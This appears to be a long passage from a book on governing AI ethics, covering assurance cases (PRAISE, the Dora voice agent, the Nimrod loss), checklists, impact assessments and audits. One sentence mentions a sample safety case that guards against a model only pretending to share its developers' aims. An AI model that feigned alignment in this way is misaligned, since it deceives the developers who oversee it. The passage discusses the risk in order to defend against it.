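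The thesis does change how people should use written requirements. A system that fails one should not go ahead. Someone also has to look for harms that the requirements missed, because a system that passes them all may still be wrong. Staff also need permission to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its recorded purpose. The clerk who knows about the violent partner should phone the applicant at work instead of writing, and note why. If several clerks do the same, the bank should start asking applicants how it can contact them safely. A clerk who skips the letter because he has a long queue has no such reason, so the bank should count his case as a failure.

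## Arguing that a system is ethically acceptable

A benefits office can meet all its written requirements and still have no good answer for a claimant who asks why it uses the software. The requirements cover speed, errors and letters separately, and nobody has argued that the system as a whole is acceptable. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have a similar problem with safety, so they write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Several research groups now want AI developers to do the same for ethics.

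### How an assurance case works

Safety cases are the oldest kind of assurance case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The UK offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Many engineers now diagram their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which the University of York developed in the 1990s, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument.

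The benefits office could write a small case about the claimants whose payments it stops by mistake.

| Part of the case | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | A claimant can get a mistaken suspension lifted before she runs out of food |
| Context | The renewal tool at this office, with phone lines open every weekday |
| Strategy | Follow her from the suspension to the repayment and add up the time |
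| Sub-claims | The letter arrives within one working day; she reaches a caseworker within one more; the money arrives within two working days of her proof |
| Evidence | Postal records, call logs and payment dates |

A checklist for the same process might read "letter sent, phone line open, payment restored on time", and staff could truthfully confirm every item. But the claimant may wait one day for the letter, another to get through by phone and two more for the money. That is four days, even if she has her proof ready, and former claimants told the office that they could buy food for about three. The claim is therefore false even though every item passes, and the office discovers this only because the strategy requires it to add up the waiting times.

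People often leave out the strategy. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader can see the test results but not why they are supposed to be enough.

An assurance case gives reasons that support its claim without proving it, because a new fact, such as a month of unanswered calls, could defeat them. Staff can use the stated context to tell when to review the case. For example, if the office closed its phone lines on Fridays, the old call logs would no longer support the argument.

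### The PRAISE pattern

Porter and colleagues designed PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance), a reusable template for ethics cases. Its top claim is that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. By this they mean that no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system, which is the contractualist test. The claim concerns use because people can misuse a well-made system and good users can't make up for unethical development.

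They illustrate the pattern with an imaginary self-driving taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within an area five miles wide. Before arguing anything, the developer has to describe the system, the local population, the usual traffic and the limits of the area.

The developer then makes separate arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy. For the benefit argument, the developer lists what each group gains, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to that group, with evidence and a plan for monitoring the gain. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The harm argument covers risks in much the same way, including anxiety, loss of privacy, lost jobs and exploitation in the supply chain as well as injury.

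The autonomy argument covers only the people closest to the system, and asks five things about them:

- whether the system pushes them into choices they wouldn't endorse;
- whether it deceives them;
- whether it responds to facts that they think matter (a woman alone in a taxi at night may not want it to pick up a drunken stag party);
- whether they can give or refuse informed consent;
- whether they can physically stop the system or get out of its way.

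Porter and colleagues accept that consent is sometimes impracticable, and suggest that a trusted regulator could then give it on people's behalf. This is a weak substitute for pedestrians, because someone who has to cross the road still cannot decline once a regulator has authorised the taxis.

Transparency is an instrumental principle, so its role is to support the other arguments. It gives readers the information they need to judge those arguments, both about the machine and about the decisions people made in building it.

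### The table that can stop a launch

Each of the three arguments produces a table of who gets what, and the justice argument is then based on all three tables. A simplified version for four groups might look like the one below. Most entries come from Porter and colleagues, and the verdicts are worked out from their rules.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
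| Passengers | Cheaper and easier journeys | Injury; cameras recording their trips | May have to share with strangers | Acceptable if they can refuse to share |
| Pedestrians | Safer driving, cleaner air | Injury; cameras recording them | Cannot opt out | Acceptable if trials show a substantial safety gain |
| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of fares or of their jobs | Must share the road with the taxis | **Blocks deployment** |
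| Operator | Profit | Lawsuits, damage to its reputation | Not assessed | Acceptable |

PRAISE rules out three combinations: a group bears only risk, a group bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, or someone close to the system has their autonomy unduly constrained. If the developer can't remove any of these that occur, it must not deploy the system as described.

The taxi drivers bear only risk, so the launch can't go ahead, however much everyone else would gain. Porter and colleagues suggest compensating them, for example through retraining or redeployment. To meet Hansson's standard, the operator could sign a contract, before the first taxi runs, that guarantees each displaced driver a funded place on a training course and a wage during it, or a cash payment for those too close to retirement to retrain. A leaflet about the course wouldn't be enough. With the contract, the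 drivers' row in the table would include a real benefit and would no longer be a reason to stop the launch.

Next, the developer checks whether the service would entrench existing inequality. Disabled passengers might be unable to get into the vehicles. Poorer residents might have to travel further to find an affordable ride if the service displaced cheaper ones. Finally, a team of experts and affected people, or their representatives, considers the tables and proposes changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues adapt this step from reflective equilibrium. In their example, the city council might have to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed standard.

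Contractualists compare complaints person by person, but each row of the table describes a typical member of a group, so it can hide risks to some members. If the taxis' cameras were poor at recognising people in wheelchairs, the pedestrians' row could still show a safety gain, because most pedestrians would be safer. A single row for "claimants" would hide the 20 wrongly suspended claimants in the same way. The check for entrenched inequality may catch such cases, but it would be safer to split a row as soon as some of its members face a much greater risk than others.

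PRAISE also has no separate step for comparing the system with its alternatives. A night bus might serve the same passengers without putting anyone out of work. A taxi driver could reasonably object to losing his job for a benefit that the city could get another way, even if the operator offered to retrain him.

### Trying the pattern on a healthcare voice agent

Dora was the first real system to go through PRAISE. It telephones patients after routine treatment such as cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, worked through the pattern in four workshops. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, which makes Dora, and the other three were at York, where PRAISE comes from. Twelve NHS trusts, the organisations that run British public hospitals, had already commissioned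 the system.

There was good evidence that Dora benefited patients and hospitals. In one study, it flagged 94% of the patients an eye specialist had concerns about and cleared 86% of the others. In a review of real calls, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. The developer had also studied the risks to patients' health and data in some detail.

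The team learned more from the workshops about clinicians, whom it had expected to benefit from fewer routine calls. Clinicians who see only difficult cases may burn out faster, and trainees may lose the practice that easy calls provide. It was also unclear who would be legally responsible if a clinician followed a wrong recommendation or ignored a correct one.

Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little say. Dora can ring 80 patients at once, which is much of its value to a hospital, but it also means that clinicians can't supervise each call or easily step in. Kaas and colleagues worried that frontline staff could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they barely control.

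Some patients can't use Dora, including those who don't speak English and those with cognitive impairments. They may still benefit indirectly, provided the hospital spends the time Dora saves on them. In one cataract service, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three or four weeks.

Kaas and colleagues found no combination that clearly ruled Dora out. To reach this verdict, they assumed that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", but they did not settle what would make a limit undue. They pointed out that NHS clinicians rarely consent individually to new procedures. The constraint is therefore normal in the NHS, but a clinician who might be blamed for Dora's mistakes could still reasonably object to it.

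The team proposed letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring with concerns, clarifying who is responsible for mistakes, and reinvesting some of the savings in staff and infrastructure. They did not report that any hospital had adopted these changes. They also had no common scale for comparing a patient's convenience with a clinician's loss of control.

Porter and colleagues set three criteria for success in advance. People should be able to complete the process, it should reveal problems that other methods miss, and it should lead to changes that make the system's effects fairer. The Dora team completed most of the process. They believed it raised issues they would otherwise have overlooked, but no comparable team tried a different method on the same system. They had proposed changes to make the system's effects fairer but had not made them. They had also not yet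 included patient representatives or frontline clinicians, so the people with the strongest potential objections hadn't had a chance to raise them.

A later study, *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, suggests how one exclusion might end. It describes a planned trial in which a large language model will hold open-ended conversations in several languages, while fixed rules still decide which patients to flag and clinicians still review the results. The current English version asks about a set list of symptoms, so its test results can't show that a freer conversation in Turkish would bring out the same information. The hospitals would need to reconsider that part of the argument.

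### What newer templates claim

Writers of assurance cases for AI have chosen different top claims, and the choice largely determines whose objections matter. *Fair by design* (2024) presents an open-source tool for arguing that a system has a particular ethical property, such as fairness. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, makes the broader claim that a system must, within its defined scope, "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life.

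That claim doesn't specify who intends the outcomes or who accepts the risks. A surveillance drone might follow the right vehicles and rarely malfunction, which could satisfy the armed forces that commissioned it. Under PRAISE, the developer would also need a row for the villagers beneath the drone's flight path, and the drone would not be ethically acceptable if they bore only risk.

*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) builds ethics cases from users' requirements, supporting evidence and expert validation. It uses a method from safety engineering that works backwards from losses. One such loss is that users can't get an understandable explanation of a decision. A system might cause this by giving a wrong explanation, perhaps because the developer chose an unsuitable method or data. Each cause leads to a recommendation, then to a requirement and a way of checking it. This gives staff a reason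 for every requirement, which most guidelines don't do.

Zhou and Chen apply the method to software that shortlists job applicants, but their seven groups of stakeholders don't include the applicants. Their "AI users" are people who rely on the system to make decisions, which here would mean recruiters. Applicants could count only as members of the general public, a group that Zhou and Chen say can be left out of their model of stakeholders' goals.

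One of Zhou and Chen's sample requirements is also that the system should display how faithful its explanations are, but they set no minimum, so a system could meet it by displaying a very low score. They criticise other checklists for relying on yes-or-no answers, yet they present their whole case through a checklist too. Theirs also requires evidence, and experts send weak answers back, so its value depends mainly on how carefully those experts check the answers.

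Other recent work focuses on how AI differs from older machines. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a traditional safety case assumes a stable design whose behaviour engineers have specified. But developers of modern AI discover much of what a system can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the underlying model without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore offer templates for safety cases that staff update as test results and monitoring data arrive. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

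One of their templates is for situations where there are no agreed right answers, so the developer argues that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. This is often the best comparison available, but it can hide a change in who gets hurt. If the benefits tool makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did, but its mistakes all fall on claimants with irregular earnings, those claimants may be much worse off than before. The office should make the comparison for each group as well as overall.

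Feakins and colleagues think developers of the most capable AI models start making the case for safety too late. In many published proposals, a model counts as safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their design, not merely because they didn't crash when tested.

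In their sample case, they argue that a model will not lead to catastrophe. They consider the dangers that the model might only pretend to share its developers' aims and that it might help people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, they set out controls during development, at release and afterwards. An ethics case should also start during development, because by the time the robo-taxis are ready for testing, the operator has spent its money and the city can no longer easily choose buses instead.

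### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions that began in about 1969. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before the accident. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

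The executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that most people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later labelled that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

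Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety". At an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, a witness similarly complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground.

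The Nimrod team had claims, evidence and an independent adviser, which is most of what PRAISE requires, but still failed. An ethics case could fail in the same way if, for example, a council that has already announced its robo-taxis assumes that they are "fair anyway" and pays a consultant to fill in the table.

### Whether the safeguards are strong enough

An assurance case begins with its conclusion, which tempts people to look for support and stop when they find some. Haddon-Cave warns that an argument in Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason. John McDermid, who later co-wrote PRAISE, and his York colleague Tim Kelly argued that a safety case should claim that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe". The top claim of PRAISE, that a system's use will be ethically acceptable, is closer to the wording they advised against. *Safety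 Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), co-written by another PRAISE author, Ibrahim Habli, calls the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that people would stop assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence, among others, has since reviewed and rejected risk cases. The new name alone would probably have changed little, because a team that believes its aircraft is safe can call the risks "tolerable" whatever the document is called.

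To guard against a foregone conclusion, Porter and colleagues tell teams not to use the pattern as a checklist, ask them to record uncertainty in the tables, and require monitoring after launch. Their rule against unacceptable combinations is the most useful safeguard, because it can stop a deployment that everyone making the decision wants. But the people who want the launch may also fill in the table. If they write "cleaner air" in the taxi drivers' benefit cell, the table no longer shows the drivers bearing only risk, and the team can argue instead about whether the benefit is minimal.

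PRAISE therefore needs somebody whose job is to attack the case. Kelly listed the lack of such people as a common trap in safety work, where more people have the skills to write a case than to challenge one. For each row of the robo-taxi table, a person outside the project could write the best objection a member of that group might make, and the operator would have to answer it in the published case. The operator should also state before the trials which results would make it withdraw its claim, because otherwise it can explain away almost any result.

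It is harder to settle who decides whether an objection is reasonable. Under PRAISE, a reasonable objector must seek terms that others with the same aim could also accept. This rules out a taxi driver who simply wants to keep a monopoly, but it also makes it easy for the operator to dismiss a driver with a good complaint by saying that he is only protecting his income. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful groups may dominate the discussion. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and they want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept.

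These safeguards help, but Porter and colleagues don't say who appoints the ethicist or what happens if the ethicist disagrees with the team. QinetiQ was also formally independent. Representatives may be easier to ignore than they seem, since three drivers can attend every meeting with twelve officials and change nothing. At a minimum, the published case should include every unresolved objection in the objector's own words, so that a regulator or court can judge for itself what was reasonable.

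The team also decides who counts as affected. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should cover the people who mine minerals for the hardware, or those who will live with its environmental effects decades from now. They admit that narrowing the scope to keep a case manageable can become "wilful myopia". If an operator leaves out the people who label its training images, it will not find out that they bear risks without receiving any benefits.

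Even for safety, nobody has shown that assurance cases work better than the alternatives. Habli and colleagues describe the evidence as poor because it consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. Other researchers think the same effort would be better put into detailed industry standards. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists several plausible benefits, such as making hidden assumptions explicit, but also warns that the wrong people may write the case.

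The Nimrod's operators could have contributed a great deal if anybody had asked them. Haddon-Cave recommended giving frontline staff a major role in future and keeping the documents short and easy to understand. The benefits office could follow both recommendations cheaply by writing a two-page case for its renewal tool, mostly about the 20 mistaken suspensions, and paying former claimants and caseworkers to look for flaws before it signs the contract.

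## Using checklists, impact assessments and audits without replacing judgement

Staff who have argued carefully that a system is acceptable still have to run it every day, and busy people forget steps they know well. A checklist is the simplest remedy. Organisations also use longer procedures, such as impact assessments and audits. An impact assessment is a documented study, ideally done before deployment, of whom a system may help or harm, and an audit is a comparison of an organisation's conduct with a standard. Few researchers have measured whether any of these procedures improve AI systems, so the best evidence on checklists comes from surgery.

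### What checklists did for surgery

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, in Tanzania, adopted a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared 3,733 patients operated on before the change with 3,955 operated on afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

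The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Many items are facts the team can check on the spot, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others make people talk, as when everyone gives their name and role, or the surgeon describes the steps most likely to go wrong.

Results from individual hospitals suggest the list helped in more than one way. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The drop in infections accounts for nearly all of that hospital's improvement. At a hospital in a rich country, staff already carried out all six safety steps the researchers tracked for 94% of patients. That figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to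 7.0%. The conversations may have helped there, or staff may have been more careful because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The overall result held whether or not an observer was in the room, but the study had no comparison hospitals, so other causes remain possible.

The Canadian province of Ontario later made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted the checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

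One explanation is that staff completed the form without doing what it said. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations, but these figures were self-reported. A study of gynaecological surgery, *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, found a mandatory form in 93% of patients' files but every item ticked in only 22%. Ontario also did not require formal team training, though nearly all the hospitals ran some educational programme. Apart from the WHO study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the list with extensive training or used a much longer list.

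Urbach suggested to HospiMedica, in *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, that a mandate may fail if hospitals don't support the checklist. His data give this little support, since hospitals that adopted the list early, and were presumably keener, did no better than the rest. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought three months was too soon to see an effect, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results over longer periods. Leape also admitted to AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, that he had "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists.

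Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the WHO hospitals reached afterwards, partly because about 60% of its patients went home the same day. Among the WHO hospitals in rich countries, the fall in deaths (from 0.9% to 0.6%) wasn't statistically significant either. Ontario's figures make it very unlikely that the checklist halved deaths there, but they are compatible with a cut of up to a fifth in the odds of dying. Checklists probably help where staff were missing an important step or conversation, but a government can't make staff take that step or have that conversation just by requiring a form.

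### Why AI needs a different kind of list

Staff can answer some questions about an AI system with a plain yes or no, just as a nurse can look at a patient's knee and see whether the surgeon has marked it. At a benefits office, for example, they can confirm that the suspension letter includes a phone number, or that somebody has tested the switch that turns automatic suspensions off. Staff who use a checklist of such items will catch real mistakes.

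Deciding whether to tick an item such as "The system is fair" requires judgement. The benefits office's screen for selecting investigations treated both age groups equally by one measure but not by another, so a developer could truthfully tick the box or leave it blank. For an item like this, a checklist can at most get the right people to discuss the problem before it is too late, as introductions and briefings do in surgery.

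The sociologist Charles Bosk and his co-authors doubt that even medicine is much like flying a plane, the usual model for checklists. The University of Pennsylvania's *Reality Check for Checklists* reports their view that baggage handling is a more realistic comparison because, like patients, bags come in all shapes, go through complicated transfers and are often in poor condition. Bosk thinks a checklist is probably good if it gets people talking about how they work, and bad if it makes the work mechanical.

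### A fairness checklist that practitioners helped to write

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist that would prompt discussion. After 14 interviews and a first draft, they held two rounds of workshops in which participants marked the items they wanted to change and those they would find especially easy or hard. All four researchers worked for Microsoft or had been interns there.

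Practitioners said fairness work depended on individuals who happened to care. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel", because there was no official moment for raising a concern. Practitioners hoped a checklist would provide that moment, so that a junior designer could question a product without being seen as a troublemaker. Some had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Once the company had an official list, it took only one person to ask for a review, and teams eventually began to delay releases over accessibility problems.

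They also feared that teams would do the minimum. One participant warned that any item with a numerical target "becomes easy to game", and another that managers are rewarded for looking as if they have done the right thing. Yet several wanted their bosses to judge them partly on fairness, because teams drop unmeasured work first when time runs short. Both points are reasonable, although they conflict.

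The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* follows the stages of a project and attaches its items to meetings that teams already hold, such as design reviews. Evidence from surgery suggests that tying checks to existing events is wise. In an Australian study that *Comparing compliance* cites, teams used the surgical checklist at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%, possibly because the final check isn't tied to any particular event.

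Madaio and colleagues ask teams to "scrutinize" their plans for harm to each group, and to find out whether any group would prefer the system not to exist. They avoid yes-or-no questions and fixed targets. A team that finds a potential harm should change the system or, if it can't, record the reason and "consider aborting development".

If a checklist item only requires a team to consider aborting, a team in a hurry can do so briefly and carry on. Under a stronger part of the list, the team defines fairness for its own system before building anything, including how far results may fall short, and later tests the system against that definition. This is harder to game than a target chosen at the last minute, though a team could still set itself an easy one.

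Practitioners expected the most trouble with consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after launch, the two activities most likely to reveal what happens to a wrongly suspended claimant. Madaio and colleagues didn't test whether the checklist changed any product. In a follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how teams adapt the checklist, since an all-purpose one can be too general to use unchanged.

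### Rewriting a weak item

Many AI checklists contain some version of "Has bias been considered?" Anyone who has ever worried about bias can answer yes. The benefits office could replace it with this:

> Which group of claimants does the screen wrongly flag most often, and how often? Why should an honest member of that group accept this? The answer must include test results for at least 500 honest claimants in each group, and the head of claims must sign it before we sign the contract. We will not buy the screen if it wrongly flags more than 5% of honest claimants in any group.

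| Part of the item | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "Which group … how often" | A general assurance that the team takes bias seriously |
| "Why should an honest member of that group accept it" | A number without a reason |
| Test results for 500 people in each group | A pass that depends on luck, or on an average |
| The head of claims signs | A bad decision that belongs to nobody |
| Before the contract, with a limit of 5% | An answer that arrives too late to matter |

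The number of people tested matters because a small test can make a bad screen look accurate. Suppose the screen wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants with irregular earnings, and the supplier tests it on only 50 of them. On average it will flag five, but in about one test in nine it will flag two or fewer, and the supplier can report a rate of 4% or less. With 500 people, a screen that bad would almost never get under the limit. Suppliers are most likely to test small groups badly, so an office that can't find 500 people should say so and have caseworkers check every flag in that group.

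The office could truthfully have ticked the old item for its earlier screen, but that screen's 10% rate of wrongful flags is too high to pass the new one. The new item still leaves room for judgement. If a screen flagged 4.5% of one group and 0.5% of another, it would pass the numerical test, but the head of claims would have to explain the difference or refuse to sign.

Practitioners seem to want this kind of detail. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 of them for *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021). While 13% had used ethical design specifications, 28% thought they would be useful. The gap was smaller for codes of conduct, which 20% had used and 24% thought would be useful. The sample was small and self-selected, recruited through social media and mailing lists.

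### What happens after a bad answer

Governments and standards bodies have produced much longer instruments. Many of their questions overlap, but the instruments differ more importantly in who reads the answers and what happens when an answer is bad.

| Instrument | What people have to show | Who reads it | What a bad answer leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (EU expert group, 2020) | How a system meets seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability | The team itself | Recommendations |
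| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | The risks and safeguards of a system that helps the federal government make decisions | The public | Stricter duties as the score rises |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU AI Act) | Who may suffer which harms, and what oversight and complaints process there will be | A regulator | No automatic bar on using the system |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | That the organisation has working policies, roles and reviews for AI | An outside certification body | No certificate until it fixes serious faults |
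| Ethics-based audit | That conduct matches stated principles | The auditor and the client | Whatever the client has agreed to |

The EU's Assessment List is voluntary. A team answers questions online and gets a chart of its strengths and weaknesses, with advice. The list is a good way to find problems nobody had thought of, and people may answer more honestly when nobody else sees their answers. But a team can still launch its system if the results are poor.

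Canada's assessment has more force. Federal departments must complete it before they automate a decision about a person or business, and they must publish the result. The score puts the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and at the highest, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must also approve the system.

A weakness of scoring is that good answers in one part of the form can make up for bad ones elsewhere. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Suppose a benefits tool scores 55% of the maximum for risk, which puts it on the third level. The reduction lowers its score to about 47% and moves it to the second level, where software may decide alone. Consulting widely and documenting its data well could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. These improvements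 don't help a claimant whose payments stop because of someone else's wages.

The fundamental rights assessment in the EU AI Act applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. In the EU, the bank and the benefits office would have to complete the assessment before first using their systems. They would describe how they plan to use the system, who is likely to be affected and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. They would then notify a regulator but wouldn't need its permission to go ahead.

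These duties were due to start in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that a new regulation moved the deadline for most high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027, so a bank that launches a credit model before then can probably skip the assessment. The European Parliament expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028, according to its *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says that the EU has only gained time. The benefits office could still do the assessment now, since it needs most of the same information to decide whether the tool is worth buying.

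ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from 2023 for managing AI across an organisation. Outside certifiers check, among other things, that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance. They return regularly after issuing a certificate. The certificate covers the organisation's management, so it doesn't show that any particular product is fair. A well-run firm could assess the risk to claimants with irregular earnings, record it properly and decide to accept it.

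Certification also tends to come late. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the OECD's catalogue of 938 tools for trustworthy AI, including 24 certification schemes and quality marks. The schemes mostly covered testing and operation, and much less often planning or data collection. By the testing stage, it may cost too much to fix biased data, and it may be too late to reconsider whether to build the system at all. Schiff and colleagues prefer impact assessments that teams repeat throughout a project and that involve the people affected.

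### An ethics-based audit at AstraZeneca

Some audits are compulsory, such as the bias audits New York City requires for hiring software. Most ethics-based audits are voluntary, and a company can use one to check whether it follows its own principles. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through such an audit, which they describe in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

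The company published its principles for AI in 2020. To put them into practice, it wrote internal compliance documents and a playbook for developers, and set up an advice service and a board to resolve difficult cases. It then commissioned an independent audit.

Earlier research had concentrated on how to measure fairness or display results, but Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties at AstraZeneca were ordinary problems of running a large company. Because the company is decentralised, its managers struggled to apply the same standards everywhere. They also had to decide which systems the audit should cover. A broad definition of AI would have included much routine statistics, while a narrow one could have left out a risky model because its developers called it something else. Staff had to hear about the new rules and change how they worked. Outcomes were also hard to measure,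 because finding out whether patients are better off takes far more work than counting training courses and completed forms.

The case shows that a multinational can carry out such an audit, and that much of the benefit may come from the preparation, when managers have to find out which systems they have and who is responsible for them. It doesn't show that any system treated people better afterwards. Faults in the principles also weaken the audit, so the auditor in a voluntary audit should report whether the principles are specific enough for a breach to be identified, as well as whether the company has breached them.

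### Compliance, values and the case for rules

An organisation can use the same checklist to catch rule-breakers or to help employees do what they already think is right. Business-ethics researchers call the first approach compliance-based and the second values-based. In *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies. Their questions included how much misconduct employees saw, whether they would report it, and whether people felt able to give managers bad news.

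Employees gave the best answers when they thought the ethics programme was mainly about shared values. Programmes that stressed compliance also helped, but less. The worst answers came from employees who thought the programme existed to protect top management from blame. Hotlines and written codes mattered less than whether the company treated people fairly and acted on its own policies.

These results come from a single survey of opinions, so they can't show what caused what. People who like their employer may rate both its ethics programme and their colleagues' honesty more highly. Still, the finding about blame fits what Madaio's participants feared. If staff believe that a fairness checklist exists to protect the company in court, they have good reason to write as little on it as possible.

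Companies that teach values still need rules, because values leave decisions to people's discretion, and discretion tends to work best for those whom the decision-maker already trusts. The legal scholar Patricia Williams gives an example in *The Alchemy of Race and Rights* (1991). She and a white colleague were looking for flats in New York. He handed over a $900 deposit in cash, with no lease or receipt, because he felt the informality built trust. Williams, who is Black, signed a long, detailed lease even though her landlords were friends. She wanted to show that she was reliable, and she couldn't count on strangers to assume it.

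Claimants are in a similar position. A confident claimant with good English may persuade a caseworker to restore her payments the same afternoon, while a frightened one may give up after the first call. Both can insist on the office's rule that money must arrive within two working days. The rule also helps a caseworker whose manager wants her to deal with something else first.

Rules also draw companies' attention to principles that cost money to follow. In Morley and colleagues' survey, 41% of practitioners said their company claimed to follow principles of privacy and security, compared with 7% for autonomy or solidarity. They point out that companies must pay for data protection because the law requires it. But many practitioners seemed to think ethical design meant little more than obeying data-protection law.

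An organisation can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by treating the rule as a minimum. A caseworker who wants to pay a claimant sooner than the rule requires, or accept weaker proof from someone in hospital, should be free to do so and should record it. A caseworker who wants to give a claimant less than the rule requires should need a colleague's agreement and a written reason that the claimant can see.

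## Who has the authority to act on an ethical concern

A caseworker at the benefits office may be free to pay one claimant early, but that doesn't help much if she thinks the renewal tool itself is unfair. She would need to know whom to tell, and that person would need the power to change the tool or switch it off. Researchers have interviewed many people inside technology companies about what happens to such concerns. They often say that their colleagues were sympathetic but the product launched unchanged.

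### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues gathered 161 studies of AI practitioners in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They then noted each paper's methods and findings and grouped the findings into themes.

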